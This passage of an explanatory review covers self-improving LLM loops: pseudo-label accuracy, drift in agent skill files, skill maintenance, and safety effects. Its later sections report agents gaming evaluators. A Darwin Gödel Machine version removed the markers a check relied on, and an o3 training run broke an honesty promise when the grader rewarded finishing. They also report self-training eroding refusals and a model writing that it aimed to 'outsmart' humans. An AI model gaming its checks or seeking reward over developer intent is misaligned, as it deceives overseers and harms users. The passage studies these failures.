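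Even the successful correction had a side effect. When the limit was missing from the list, the model increasingly counted the next number above it. For example, it might include 17 when asked to count prices of at most 16. By round 3, it overcounted in 18% to 38% of such attempts. Only 4 of the 10,924 relevant training tasks had a list without the limit, so the model had almost no chance to learn the difference during training. Chauhan and colleagues could not establish that this caused the overcounting, but the result is a good reason to test a correction on cases the model previously got right as well as those it got wrong.

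### When wrong labels cancel out

Some wrong labels don't cause this problem. Each training step combines updates from many questions, and *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) found that a question's own update accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question. Whether a wrong label does harm therefore depends mainly on how its update combines with the others.

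Errors in unrelated directions largely cancel. If each of B questions contributes an error of similar size, the sum of these errors grows roughly with √B, while the sum of updates that share a direction grows with B. With 256 questions, the unrelated errors add up to about 16 times the size of one error, while the shared updates add up to 256 times the size of one update.

Wilson and colleagues measured the cosine of the angle between updates based on rewards that contained errors and updates based on correct rewards, where 1 means the same direction. When they reversed about 20% of the rewards at random, the estimated cosine stayed at about 1. When they reversed the same share by a rule that penalised the longest correct answers and rewarded the shortest wrong ones, it fell to 0.29. When the rule reversed 31% of the rewards, the cosine was −0.13, so training would have made the model worse.

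On all five models tested, the errors from majority votes behaved like random ones. This helps to explain why training on votes can improve a model even when many of the labels are wrong, which an analysis of one question at a time cannot explain. But the training runs were short and used existing mathematics problems, and training on correct answers still worked better than training on votes. On one test set, the accuracy of the model's majority answer rose from 74.7% to 77.2% with votes and to 84.5% with correct answers. A proposer that learns which questions earn a reward could also concentrate practice on related mistakes, which would then no longer cancel out.

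Voting can fail completely when the errors coincide. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) reports that a 1.7B model trained on its own votes learned to answer 1 to nearly every question. Its average reward rose from 1.35 to 2.00 while its accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4%, about the share of questions whose correct answer was 1. The paper's remedy stops the reward from directly reinforcing the words of the final answer. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a 1.5B model trained on competition problems where its majority answer was almost always wrong. Its answers became nearly unanimous, and its accuracy fell to zero.

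### How R-Zero's labels got worse

R-Zero, which takes its labels from the solver's votes, shows a slower decline. Huang and colleagues sampled 200 questions from each of the first three rounds and treated GPT-4o's answers as correct. The share of correct pseudo-labels fell from 79% to 69% and then to 63%.

Harder questions contributed to the fall. The solver from the first round got 59% of that round's questions right, but only 47% of the third round's. As the earlier filtering calculation showed, when right answers become rarer, errors make up a larger share of the answers that an evaluator of constant quality accepts.

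A second check used Gemini's answers as the reference and compared the usual pair of models with a version in which one model played both roles:

| Round | Correct labels, two models | Correct labels, one shared model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71.0% | 63.4% |
| 2 | 56.2% | 46.6% |
| 3 | 48.8% | 32.6% |
| 4 | 42.2% | 33.8% |

The shared model's labels were less accurate in every round. Huang and colleagues suggest that a model becomes overconfident when it answers its own questions. This fits Chen and colleagues' finding that an evaluator's training history matters. However, keeping two models only slowed the decline.

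Huang and colleagues argue that wrong labels are not the only reason R-Zero eventually gets worse. Their smallest model, with 0.6 billion weights, began to decline after a round with 70.6% correct labels, while the model with 4 billion weights kept improving until only 48.8% of its labels were correct. But the small model's first decline was just 0.24 points, and its first clear drop, of 2.1 points, came in round 3, when about half of its labels were correct. This weakens the evidence that models tolerate very different levels of error. Loss of variety in the questions, which the researchers also suggest as a cause, could still play a part.

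Keeping only labels with strong agreement does not solve the problem. *Tempo-Zero* (2026) compared a 4B solver's votes on questions about videos with answers computed by code. For 56.8% of the questions, the majority answer was wrong or a tie left no majority, and a filter for agreement would have kept a wrong label for 21.3%.

### DiagEvo: practising on recorded mistakes

*Learning What to Practice* (Wei, Ding and colleagues, 2026) adds two safeguards to a loop like R-Zero's. Its system, DiagEvo, keeps a record of the solver's recurring mistakes and filters out questions with closely divided votes.

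After each round, a separate language model compares an answer that matched the pseudo-label with one that didn't. It looks for the earliest difference in their reasoning and stores a general description of the mistake. In one case, two attempts at the equation log₂(x − 1) + log₂(x − 5) = 3 produced the same two candidate solutions, but only one attempt checked whether they were greater than 5. The model stored the mistake as a failure to check candidates against the original equation's domain.

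The proposer then writes questions that target such mistakes. It also writes some questions freely, in case there are weaknesses that the memory has missed. If z is the number of recorded failures from unresolved causes, divided by the number in round 1, the share of free questions is

1 / (1 + 2z)

In round 2, z is 1, so a third of the questions are free. If the failures fell by half, that share would rise to a half. The loop marks a cause as "mastered" when the most common answer gets an average of at least 70% of the votes on questions that target it. For the missing check, this figure rose from 48.2% to 75.0% over three measurements. The loop reactivates the cause if the solver repeats the mistake in training.

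The filter uses 12 answers to each question. The most common answer must have between 25% and 75% of the votes, and at least 1.6 times as many votes as the runner-up. For example, a vote of six to three passes, but six to four does not, because a few different answers could have changed the result.

Without the memory or the runner-up rule, the share of correct pseudo-labels fell from 83% in round 1 to 65% in round 5. A solver trained with the memory labelled 72% of the round-5 questions correctly, and one trained with both safeguards labelled 75% correctly. These figures are more reliable than R-Zero's because Wei and colleagues had people verify the reference answers.

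DiagEvo also improved for longer. With an 8B model, its average mathematics score peaked at 72.3% in round 5, then fell to 72.0% and 71.4%. With the filter but without the memory, the score peaked at 69.5% in round 3 and fell to 68.0% by round 7. The researchers used 600 questions with known answers to choose the best round. A loop without such questions might continue past its peak.

The safeguards still depend on agreement between answers. If eight of 12 answers make the same mistake, the question can pass the filter. The memory may then record the correct reasoning as the fault, because the separate model looks for differences from the pseudo-label without verifying which answer is right. A cause can also count as mastered because the solver has become consistently wrong.

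### R-Few: anchoring the loop with human examples

*Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (Yu, Liang et al., 2025) keeps R-Zero's basic loop but adds a small supply of human data. In its system, R-Few, each prompt to the proposer contains zero to five randomly chosen human examples. The examples keep the proposer close to questions that people would ask, and prompts without any leave room for new kinds of question. The solver trains on human and generated questions, concentrating on medium difficulty and giving the human questions extra weight.

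R-Few takes its examples from WebInstruct, a collection of about 232,000 questions. Each prompt contains only a few examples, but they are drawn from 1% or 5% of the collection, which is roughly 2,300 or 11,600 questions.

| Training | Average on nine benchmarks, 4B | Average on nine benchmarks, 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.9% | 49.9% |
| R-Zero | 48.2% | 53.7% |
| R-Few with 1% of the human data | 49.9% | 55.1% |
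| R-Few with 5% of the human data | 50.7% | 56.7% |
| General-Reasoner, with all the human data | 54.3% | 56.0% |

With the larger model, 5% of the human data was enough to match General-Reasoner, a model trained on the full collection, but a gap of 3.6 points remained with the smaller model.

The human examples also seem to have kept the questions from degenerating. R-Zero's score for variety of wording fell from 35 to below 20 in the first 50 training steps. It later recovered, but mainly because the questions had become much longer and contained more word combinations. With the human examples, R-Few's questions stayed about the same length and kept their variety. Yu and colleagues found that human examples from one subject usually helped most in that subject, so developers can use them to steer what the loop learns.

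These measurements cover the form of the questions, not the accuracy of their pseudo-labels. The experiments also do not separate the two uses of human data. Examples in the proposer's prompts may have kept the loop from drifting, or the solver may have gained mostly from training on thousands of reliable answers. A run that used the human data only in the proposer's prompts would help settle this.

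## What happens to stored skills over many rounds, and how are they maintained?

Even a good skill file can drift. Stored skills need occasional revision because software changes, agents move to new models, and long files cost money to read. Developers increasingly leave these revisions to the agents, often without testing the result.

### Thirty rewrites without an evaluator

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills*, studied the effects of such rewriting. They gave six models expert-written skills, each with a one-sentence description of its topic, and asked them to find problems and improve the text. The models received no tasks, test results or judgments. Each model kept revising its own latest version, for thirty rounds in all. Agents running on the same model attempted benchmark tasks with the original skill and with versions from several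 rounds.

| Benchmark | No skill | Expert's skill | After 30 rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|
| SkillsBench | Not tested | 40.2% | 25.7% |
| LogicBench (logic questions) | About 71% | 86.2% | 71.4% |
| MedCalc-Bench (medical calculations) | 81.1% | 89.7% | 78.7% |

After thirty rewrites, skills no longer provided any benefit on the two question sets. On SkillsBench, the average pass rate fell by 7.1 points after one rewrite, 10.9 after five and 14.6 after thirty. One model, MiMo-V2.5-Pro, gained 2.3 points from its first rewrite, but by round 30 all six models had lost between 10.3 and 23.0 points.

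GPT-5.6-Luna ran the whole benchmark sixteen times with each version of the skills and did worse with the rewritten ones every time, so bad luck does not explain the loss. It solved 14 tasks at least once with the original skills but never with the rewritten ones, while the reverse was true of only two tasks.

### What the rewriting removes

Guo and colleagues suspected that the models were replacing the experts' knowledge with what the models would have written anyway. To test this, they had each model write ten skills unaided, from only the one-sentence topic. They then split each expert skill into items, such as list entries, paragraphs and blocks of code. A language model judged how many of the ten unaided skills contained each item, and whether the rewritten skill kept the item's full meaning.

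In the shop example, all ten unaided skills would probably include "put all dates into one format". They might all leave out "keep refunds, which have the same order number as the purchase", because that instruction comes from experience with this shop's exports.

After thirty rounds, only 23.1% of the items that appeared in none of the unaided skills survived, compared with 84.2% of those that appeared in all ten. On SkillsBench, about half of the expert-only items disappeared in the first rewrite. By round 30, the models had restored only 6% of them, compared with 30% of the other items that the first rewrite had removed. In a sample of 20 tasks judged by two other models, expert-only items also disappeared far more often than other items.

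Having a different model rewrite the skills would probably not help much, because models tend to lack the same knowledge. An item missing from one model's unaided skills was also missing from another's 82% of the time, compared with the 48% expected if the gaps were unrelated. When GPT-5.6-Luna and GPT-6.1-Sol used each other's rewritten skills, both still did worse than with the originals.

### Does the missing content cause the loss?

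To test whether losing expert-only content affected performance, Guo and colleagues restored lost items to the round-30 skills after removing any weakened or altered versions that would contradict them. On SkillsBench, the pass rate rose from 25.7% to 34.5% with the expert-only items restored, to 30.1% with the other lost items restored, and to 35.8% with all lost items restored.

This shows that the lost content matters, but not that an expert-only item is worth more than another item. Going by the published loss rates, the expert-only version put back about 1.8 times as many items, which could explain why it recovered twice as much.

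A second experiment controlled for length by deleting the same number of words, a little under a quarter of each original skill, from either the expert-only items or the rest. Deleting expert-only text lowered the average pass rate of two models by 4.6 points, while deleting the other text raised it by 0.6. The gap between the two deletions was 8.0 points for GPT-5.6-Luna but only 2.3 points, or two tasks out of 87, for GPT-6.1-Sol.

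The clearest evidence comes from τ²-bench, where a written policy tells a customer-service agent what it may do. Thirty rewrites of the policy cut two models' pass rates from 64.0% to 25.6% and from 72.6% to 18.9%. Restoring the expert-only rules raised the rates to 48.2% and 37.8%, while restoring the other lost rules made almost no difference.

Guo and colleagues used these findings to build SkillDiff, which leaves the expert's text unchanged but tags every item that appears in none of the model's ten unaided skills. It also adds an instruction to copy the tagged items into the agent's plan exactly as written. The average SkillsBench pass rate rose by 4.8 points over the original skills. All six models improved, with gains ranging from 1.1 points, which is one task, to 12.6. The experiment did not test tags on randomly chosen items, so some of the gain may come from simply reminding the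 agent to follow the skill closely.

The decline over thirty rounds occurred because nothing evaluated the rewrites, so it does not show that every loop ruins its skills. *Explore, Execute, Evolve* (2026) revised a simulated robot's skills using further successful attempts. Two updates raised the robot's first-try success rate from 58.0% to 70.0%, although the gains were not steady from one update to the next. However, feedback can protect only what it covers. If the shop tested only date formats, a rewrite could still drop the refund rule.

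### How Salesforce and Warp control edits

Two software companies have described loops that revise skills using feedback from their own staff. Both publish these accounts to promote their engineering, and one of them, Warp, also sells software for running such loops.

In *Closing the Loop*, Sechdeva describes how Salesforce maintains a skill for writing other skills. Contributors submit each new skill as a pull request, a proposed change that colleagues can discuss before merging. Reviewers kept making the same comments, so the company added their advice to the skill-writing skill, and a weekly job now looks for advice that is still missing.

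The job continues only if it finds at least 15 merged pull requests that created skills, so that one reviewer's taste does not dominate. It also stops if an earlier proposal is still open. A model groups similar comments and ranks them by frequency and severity. An editing agent then makes at most five improvements and changes at most 100 lines.

The revised skill must pass three kinds of test:

- Agents with more than 80 other skills installed receive 20 requests, half of which should trigger the skill being tested.
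- A program checks 21 rules on matters such as file names and formatting.
- Language models grade the quality of the instructions.

If any result gets worse, the job abandons the update. Otherwise, it submits a draft pull request for a person to review.

In the first six cycles, the loop changed the skill only twice. Sechdeva interprets this as convergence, meaning the loop was running out of things to fix. But three of those cycles stopped at the opening check, which counts merged pull requests, and a week with few merges would fail that check even if the skill still had many faults. In the seventh cycle, after the company had changed its formatting conventions, reviewers flagged outdated guidance in five pull requests and the loop corrected it.

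Salesforce measures success by how often reviewers repeat a comment. This is a sensible measure of whether the skill has incorporated their advice, but reviewers can also repeat themselves less because they are busy or have given up. The measure also does not show whether the finished skills help agents do better work.

Warp, which makes tools for programmers, uses a similar pattern with Claude. Its founder, Zach Lloyd, demonstrated it in Anthropic's webinar *How Warp builds self improving agents on Claude*. One agent sorts and labels incoming bug reports, and staff comment when a label is wrong. On a schedule, a second agent collects the comments and proposes a small edit to the sorting skill, which a person reviews as a pull request. Warp's guide *Build a self-improving agent* recommends running the second agent weekly and letting it edit only a companion file, not the shared skill.

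Feedback can be wrong, and Lloyd had no complete solution. He suggested collecting more feedback, having the agent check it, and relying on the final human review. He said Warp's staff judge progress themselves, looking at figures such as the time taken to merge a change.

Warp has since automated more of the feedback. Kodithala reports in *The missing feedback loop for software factories* that model graders now score a sample of runs, 25% by default, and that every few hours an agent studies the failures and proposes edits. Staff merged more than ten of these edits in a few days. One followed a run in which an agent used 275 mouse, keyboard and screenshot actions to check a one-line change to a web page.

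The number of merged edits shows that staff found the proposals acceptable, but it doesn't show that the agents improved. Warp's *Closing the loop with self-improving cloud software factories* acknowledges that these loops are not true controlled comparisons, so Warp also runs different configurations on the same reference tasks, typically five to ten.

Guo and colleagues' results suggest a risk in some of Warp's advice. Kodithala tells the editing agent to redraft a skill as a whole instead of piling on additions, and the guide recommends general principles over specific rules. Both practices keep skills short, but general principles are what a model is most likely to write unaided, and a redraft may drop the odd, specific rule that only an expert would know. Warp's edits are safer than blind rewriting because they respond to real failures and a person reviews them, but the reviewer should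 check what each edit deletes as well as what it adds.

SkillOpt, another method for revising skills, is more cautious. It changes existing text only if the proposed edit matches exactly one passage in the file, and otherwise keeps the current file (*Beyond Endpoint Performance*, 2026).

### Versions, tests and rollback

The system in *From Interaction Traces to Persistent Skills* (2026), which operates computers through their screens, freezes its skill library at the start of each round. Every task in the round uses the same snapshot, and accepted changes take effect only in the next round. If skills changed while tasks were running, nobody could tell which version produced which result.

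Version history also makes rollback possible. Warp stores its skills and agent settings as version-controlled files, so staff can see each change, approve it, and revert it if it causes trouble. Its proposals also record the failed runs that prompted them, which helps a reviewer decide later whether an old rule is still needed. But rolling back a skill does not undo work already done with it. If a bad version had deleted the shop's refunds in May and June, the bookkeeper would have to restore the earlier version and clean both months' exports again.

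Testing changes to the skill library before accepting them reduces the need for rollback. *SELM* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) runs each proposed library on a separate set of selection tasks and keeps it only if it scores higher than the current one. With Claude Opus 4.6 on SpreadsheetBench, a set of spreadsheet tasks, the full system scored 56.5%. Without this check, it scored 42.5%, slightly below the 44.3% that the model achieved with no skills.

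### Deciding which skills to retire

A library that only grows will collect faulty and outdated skills, and agents may retrieve them in place of good ones. SELM gives each skill s a utility score u, which it updates after each round in which an agent has used the skill:

u(s) ← 0.6u(s) + 0.4r̄<sub>s</sub>

Here r̄<sub>s</sub> is the average score on the tasks that used the skill. If a skill starts at 0.8 and tasks using it then average 0.2, its utility falls to 0.56, 0.42 and 0.33 over the next three rounds. SELM retires a skill when its utility drops below a threshold or when the agent that edits the library has voted it down too often.

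SELM moves retired skills into a "graveyard" and blocks reuse of their names. Without the graveyard, the SpreadsheetBench score fell from 56.5% to 50.4%. In a run with a smaller model, the library began with five skills, gained nine and retired three.

SELM does not retire skills just because they haven't been used lately. An unused skill gets no new results, so its score stays the same. Hu and colleagues warn that a skill with no use today may be needed for a later task. The shop, for example, might use its year-end skill only once a year.

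The utility score has a weakness, because it measures how well tasks went, not how much the skill helped. These invented skills show the difference:

| Skill | Pass rate without it | Pass rate with it | Gain | Sensible decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconciling foreign payments | 5% | 30% | 25 points | Keep and improve |
| Formatting dates | 90% | 90% | None | Retire |
| Detecting fraud | 10% | 10% | None | Repair or replace |

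SELM would give the date skill the highest utility, although the agent no longer needs it, and might retire the payments skill, which helps most. Measuring the gain from each skill would keep the payments skill but could not distinguish the other two. *Beyond Gain* (2026) proves that no rule based only on the difference a skill makes can distinguish a task the model has mastered from one it still cannot do. The paper argues that retirement should depend on what the model can do without the skill. This requires running the agent without the skill occasionally, and again whenever the shop changes models.

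Retirement also needs to be reversible. *EvoMoSkill* (2026) compares each specialised skill's current success rate on a fixed set of tasks with its rate when the skill was admitted. It retires a skill only after a sustained decline, and keeps the retired skill as an inactive draft that the loop can revise and test again.

*Trackable Skill Library Lifecycle Management for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) manages stored skills in a loop that also trains the model's weights. The loop protects new skills until there is enough evidence to judge them. It permanently removes skills that prove harmful and rejects new ones that closely resemble them. Once the model has learned a skill in its weights, the loop retires the stored version, but can create it again if the model later loses that ability.

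### Updating skills during a run

All these safeguards depend on the loop being able to wait until a task is over before it changes anything. *PILOT in the Loop* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) argues that changes made then often come too late. A lesson extracted after a run cannot improve that run, and testing the lesson requires another one.

In PILOT, a worker agent does the task while a supervisor, running on the same model, follows its progress. The supervisor can redirect or stop the worker and can write new skills during the run. In one case, several processors were sharing a calculation, and the worker's code added the same constant once for each processor. The supervisor told the worker to add the constant once, after combining the results, and the worker fixed the code.

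On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks, PILOT passed 71.9% of tasks with the model GLM-5.1 and 71.3% with Kimi-K2.6. The best competing harness reached 66.9% with each model. PILOT started these runs without any skills from earlier tasks, so they test its supervision rather than its learning.

The researchers read the records of successful runs and found that the supervisor's corrections had helped in only 2.3% of GLM-5.1's successes and 10.6% of Kimi-K2.6's. For GLM-5.1, that accounts for less than two points of PILOT's six-point lead over Pi, the harness it was built on, so most of the lead must have another cause.

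To test the learning, Xiao and colleagues ran the same tasks again and again, carrying skills forward from one sweep to the next:

| Harness and model | First sweep | Best sweep | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| PILOT, GLM-5.1 | 66.3% | 80.9% | 14.6 points |
| PILOT, Kimi-K2.6 | 68.5% | 80.9% | 12.4 points |
| OpenCode, GLM-5.1 | Not stated | Not stated | 7.9 points |
| Pi, GLM-5.1 | Not stated | Not stated | 2.3 points |

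Taking the best of 21 sweeps exaggerates the gains, just as picking the best of 20 equally good skills overstates the chosen skill's pass rate. With 89 tasks, chance alone could produce a gain of up to about nine points, but Pi gained only 2.3 under the same rule, so chance probably explains only part of PILOT's gain. The amount of text the agents generated per task is a steadier measure because it is averaged over several sweeps. It fell by 42.9% with GLM-5.1 and 47.4% with Kimi-K2.6.

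However, the agents practised on the same tasks used to score them, so the experiment does not show that the skills help on new tasks. It also does not show whether writing skills during a run is better than writing them afterwards, because the three harnesses differ in other ways. A direct test would keep PILOT's supervisor but have it write the skills only after the run.

PILOT's learning experiment also depends on an offline cycle. Every task in a sweep starts from the same frozen library. After the sweep, the harness keeps only the skills written during runs that passed the benchmark's tests. The experiment therefore supports drafting skills during a run, but not releasing them without a check. In the shop, a supervisor could stop the agent as soon as refunds began to disappear and draft a rule to keep them from being lost. The harness could then test the rule overnight on old exports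 before adding it to the library.

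## Can a loop make an agent less safe as it becomes more capable?

An overnight test on old exports would show whether a new rule saves the shop's refunds, but not whether the agent still refuses to email the customer list to a stranger, because no task in the test involves such a request.

This gap can make an agent less safe even without an attacker. Suppose one version of an agent completes 78% of its tasks and refuses 99% of harmful requests, while another completes 80% and refuses 60%. An evaluator that measures only task success will choose the second. Although the loop doesn't favour unsafe behaviour, it does nothing to protect safe behaviour, so learning can reduce it without anyone noticing.

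In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) use "misevolution" to mean self-improvement that changes an agent in unintended and sometimes harmful ways. They looked for it in four places where agents store what they learn: the model's weights, the memory, the tools, and the workflow (the sequence of steps a system follows on every task).

### Training on harmless tasks

To study changes in the weights, Shao and colleagues tested published models before and after self-training. Four came from Absolute Zero, which trains a model on short Python puzzles that it writes itself. The researchers sent each model harmful requests from standard test sets, such as the 400 in HarmBench, and used other models to judge whether the responses were safe. All four Absolute Zero models became less safe after training. The researchers also reran the training on two 7B models, measured safety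 every 10 steps, and found that it declined gradually over 200 steps.

A 70B Llama model trained on planning tasks from a loop called AgentGen also became less safe. So did SEAgent, which operates a computer and builds its practice from its recent failures. After training, SEAgent carried out harmful instructions that it had previously refused, and it no longer avoided phishing websites.

Safety fell even when the training data contained nothing explicitly harmful. Shao and colleagues suggest that the safety training these models receive is shallow, so later training easily erodes it. The effect may not be specific to loops, since earlier researchers found that ordinary training on harmless data can also weaken a model's refusals. Comparing models before and after self-training cannot show whether self-set tasks do more damage than human-written ones. At least two of the Absolute Zero models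 also had less safety training to lose, because they started from base models, which developers have not yet trained to act as assistants.

The Absolute Zero paper itself reported a different kind of warning sign. While proposing a task, its Llama-3.1-8B model wrote that the aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans", which Zhao and colleagues called an "uh-oh moment". The statement is weak evidence of any wider goal because the loop rewards the proposer for tasks that the solver usually fails. The tests with harmful requests are better evidence because they measure what the models do.

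### What an agent can learn from its memory

An agent can become less safe without any change to its weights. Shao and colleagues had a coding agent, running on Qwen3-Coder-480B, work through a set of real software repairs for three rounds and summarise the strategies it found. They then gave it requests for malicious programs, with and without those strategies in its context. With the strategies, its refusal rate fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and the share of requests that produced harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. Some of this decline in safety may come from filling the context with coding advice of any kind.

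A second experiment tested whether agents copy past behaviour that earned good ratings. The researchers wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with a history of actions and feedback followed by a new request. In one case, Gemini-2.5-Pro offered a user with a gunshot wound only reassurance and a suggestion to breathe deeply. In more than 60% of cases, leading models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet, chose actions that matched past success but harmed the user or the business. None did so without the histories. The researchers wrote the histories to be misleading, so the figure measures how easily a bad record can sway a model, not how often real agents build up such a record.

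One simulation did let the record build up by itself. A customer-service agent handled 100 rounds of requests, and the researchers gave it ten test queries every ten rounds. Its behaviour stayed stable until round 60, when its safety collapsed. Shortly before, it had received a high rating after granting an unreasonable refund, and it then began to treat refunds as a way to earn high ratings. One simulation with ten queries per test is thin evidence, but it suggests that developers should test an agent after each change to its memory, since a single entry can alter its behaviour.

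### Tools and workflows

For tools, Shao and colleagues gave agents 25 pairs of tasks. The first task in each pair was harmless, such as extracting files from an archive, and gave the agent a reason to write a tool it could keep. The second needed more care. For example, an archive might contain a file path that leads outside the chosen folder, so extracting it could overwrite system files.

Across eight models, the agent handled the second task unsafely in 65.5% of cases on average. In 34.5% of cases the stored tool was faulty, and in 31.0% the tool was sound but the agent used it without a necessary check. The figure of "over 76%" in the paper's introduction is the result for the worst model. The experiment shows that a tool written for a harmless job can carry a flaw into a job where the flaw matters. It doesn't show that reusing tools makes an agent less careful, because it doesn't compare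 these agents with agents that write new code each time.

Agents were even worse at checking tools that came from outside. The researchers hid malicious code in copies of eight popular software projects, producing 371 samples, and asked agents to turn them into tools. The best of six models refused only 7.28% of the samples.

The workflow experiment used AFlow, a program that searches for the sequence of steps that scores best on coding problems. After 20 rounds, the model in the winning workflow wrote three answers and then chose among them. On requests for malicious programs, the refusal rate fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, and the share of requests that produced harmful code rose from 54.4% to 83.1%.

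The final choice favoured detailed answers, and a working malicious program contains more detail than a harmless imitation of one. A rough calculation shows how strong this effect can be. If each attempt had a 36.3% chance of being a refusal, and the workflow chose a refusal only when all three attempts refused, the refusal rate would be

0.363<sup>3</sup> = 4.8%

This is close to the measured 5.6%, although attempts at the same request are not really independent. A step that improves ordinary answers can therefore remove most refusals without changing the model.

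### How much the simple remedies recover

Shao and colleagues tried a remedy for each route. They gave one Absolute Zero model extra safety training. They told agents with memories to treat those memories as references rather than rules, told agents to assess outside code before adopting it, and added an instruction to the AFlow workflow to consider safety when choosing an answer.

| What changed | Measure | Before learning | After learning | With the remedy |
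|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights (Absolute Zero, 7B) | Safe responses | Above 62.75% | 59.5% | 62.75% |
| Memory (coding strategies) | Malicious requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Memory (coding strategies) | Harmful code produced | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| Memory (misleading histories) | Unsafe responses | 0% | 71.8% | 51.4% |
| Tools (outside code, Qwen3-235B) | Malicious projects refused | Does not apply | 7.28% | 69.0% |
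| Workflow | Harmful code produced | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

For memory and workflow, the instructions recovered only about a fifth to two-fifths of the lost safety. The instruction to assess outside code worked far better, but about three in ten malicious projects still got through. The researchers also proposed scanning each new tool for known weaknesses and having a model check it again whenever an agent reuses it, but they did not test this.

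Stronger remedies can have drawbacks. *ANCHOR* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which adding examples of refusals to an agent's stored experience slowed the decline but also made the agent refuse harmless requests. Developers therefore need to test agents on both harmful and harmless requests.

### ANCHOR: supervising the loop from outside

ANCHOR adds a separate language model that supervises the loop throughout training. The supervisor reads the proposer's tasks, the solver's reasoning and answers, and statistics on how many answers passed. It can point out a mistake or a risk but must not supply the right answer. The system summarises its comments and adds them to the proposer's and solver's instructions in later steps.

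Shi and colleagues applied this to Absolute Zero and R-Zero. To check that ongoing feedback does more than a well-written prompt, they also ran each loop with fixed instructions taken from ANCHOR. The table shows the average share of harmful requests that succeeded on three test sets:

| Loop and model | Before training | Loop alone | With fixed instructions | With ANCHOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute Zero, Coder 3B | 15.6% | 24.1% | 23.5% | 22.5% |
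| Absolute Zero, 7B | 20.9% | 19.7% | 19.6% | 19.1% |
| Absolute Zero, Coder 7B | 18.2% | 21.1% | 19.7% | 16.2% |
| Absolute Zero, Coder 14B | 13.7% | 15.6% | 15.0% | 13.9% |
| R-Zero, 4B | 20.1% | 16.0% | 14.1% | 10.0% |
| R-Zero, 8B | 19.2% | 12.8% | 11.2% | 7.9% |

Absolute Zero made three of its four models less safe on this measure, but R-Zero made both of its models safer. Self-training therefore does not always make a model respond less safely to harmful requests.

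Shao and colleagues' test with misleading histories gives the opposite result for R-Zero. The 8B model resisted the misleading histories in 61.0% of cases before training and 34.1% afterwards, and the 4B model's rate fell from 56.1% to 29.3%. Three of the four Absolute Zero models also got worse. An agent can thus become safer in one respect and less safe in another, so a developer who ran only one of these tests would misjudge R-Zero.

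ANCHOR raised the two R-Zero models' resistance to 73.2% and 53.7%. It helped the Absolute Zero models less, adding between zero and 9.7 points over the loop alone. All the published percentages fit a test with 41 cases, so a gain of 9.7 points amounts to about four cases.

The supervision had little effect on ability. Average scores in coding and mathematics moved by less than two points in either direction. Feedback on execution results helped more than feedback on any other stage, and reviewing only some of the work gave most of the benefit. But the supervisor had 30 billion weights, more than any of the models it supervised, so the experiment doesn't show how well a supervisor would do with a model more capable than itself.

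### Gaming the evaluator

In the cases so far, safety fell because the evaluator did not measure it. Gaming is a different failure, in which an agent raises its score without doing what the developers wanted. The agent in the *SkillsBench* experiment came close to this when it filled its skill with the identifiers its tests would check. One version of the Darwin Gödel Machine (2025), a coding agent that rewrites its own code, passed a check for invented tool results by removing the markers that the check relied on.

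Even a very small model can learn to game an evaluator when it grades its own answers. In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Zhong (2026) had a model with two billion weights answer questions, mostly about itself, and rate each answer from 0 to 9. The ratings were then used as the reward in training. Across 60 runs, the models developed very different habits, and at least one began to declare its own answers complete and worthy of "a full Band 10/10". Zhong describes this as a toy project, but it shows that a model can game its evaluator without planning to, because training makes any wording that raises the rating more common.

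A more capable model might work out what its evaluator rewards and aim for that. Researchers call this reward-seeking. It is hard to detect because, as long as the evaluator rewards the intended behaviour, a reward-seeking model acts just like one that follows its developers' intentions.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separate the two by changing what a model believes. They train two copies of the model on invented documents, such as memos and news articles. In one copy's documents, the grader (the program that scores answers in training) prefers a certain behaviour and the developers prefer its opposite. In the other copy's documents, the preferences are the other way round. The measure is

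gap = R(grader for, developers against) − R(grader against, developers for)

where R is how often the model shows the behaviour. A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. The researchers first tried the method on models they had trained to please a known party, and it identified the right party in each.

They then applied it to different stages of a training run for OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. In one test, the model has promised to be honest but can finish a coding task only by breaking the promise:

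| Stage of training | Promise broken if grader rewards finishing | Promise broken if grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late model's honesty depended heavily on what it believed the grader would reward. The tendency to side with the grader also rose on average during the run across 14 coding evaluations of harmless style choices, such as single or double quotation marks, though not equally in all of them.

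Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the kinds of task they tested. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) did not reproduce the effect in Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after similar training.

### When reward-seeking spreads

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues at Apollo Research, offers a way to analyse such differences by describing mathematically which pressures in reinforcement learning make a trait more common. The framework predicts that, with the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as reward-seeking. *Physics of RL*, an earlier analysis, similarly found that in a simplified model, reward-seeking could take over even if it was very rare at first, provided training was varied enough.

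For example, if a model takes 1,000 training steps in one environment, training can reinforce a habit that works only there 1,000 times. If the same steps are spread evenly across 100 environments, training can reinforce each local habit only ten times, but it can still reinforce the habit of finding out what the grader rewards, which works in all of them, 1,000 times.

By this argument, a small loop such as Absolute Zero is probably under less pressure of this kind than a leading company's training run, because it has only three kinds of task and one executor. A loop that practices in many environments would be under more of it. But the o3 and Olmo studies examined ordinary training runs, so their results may not carry over to loops that set their own tasks.

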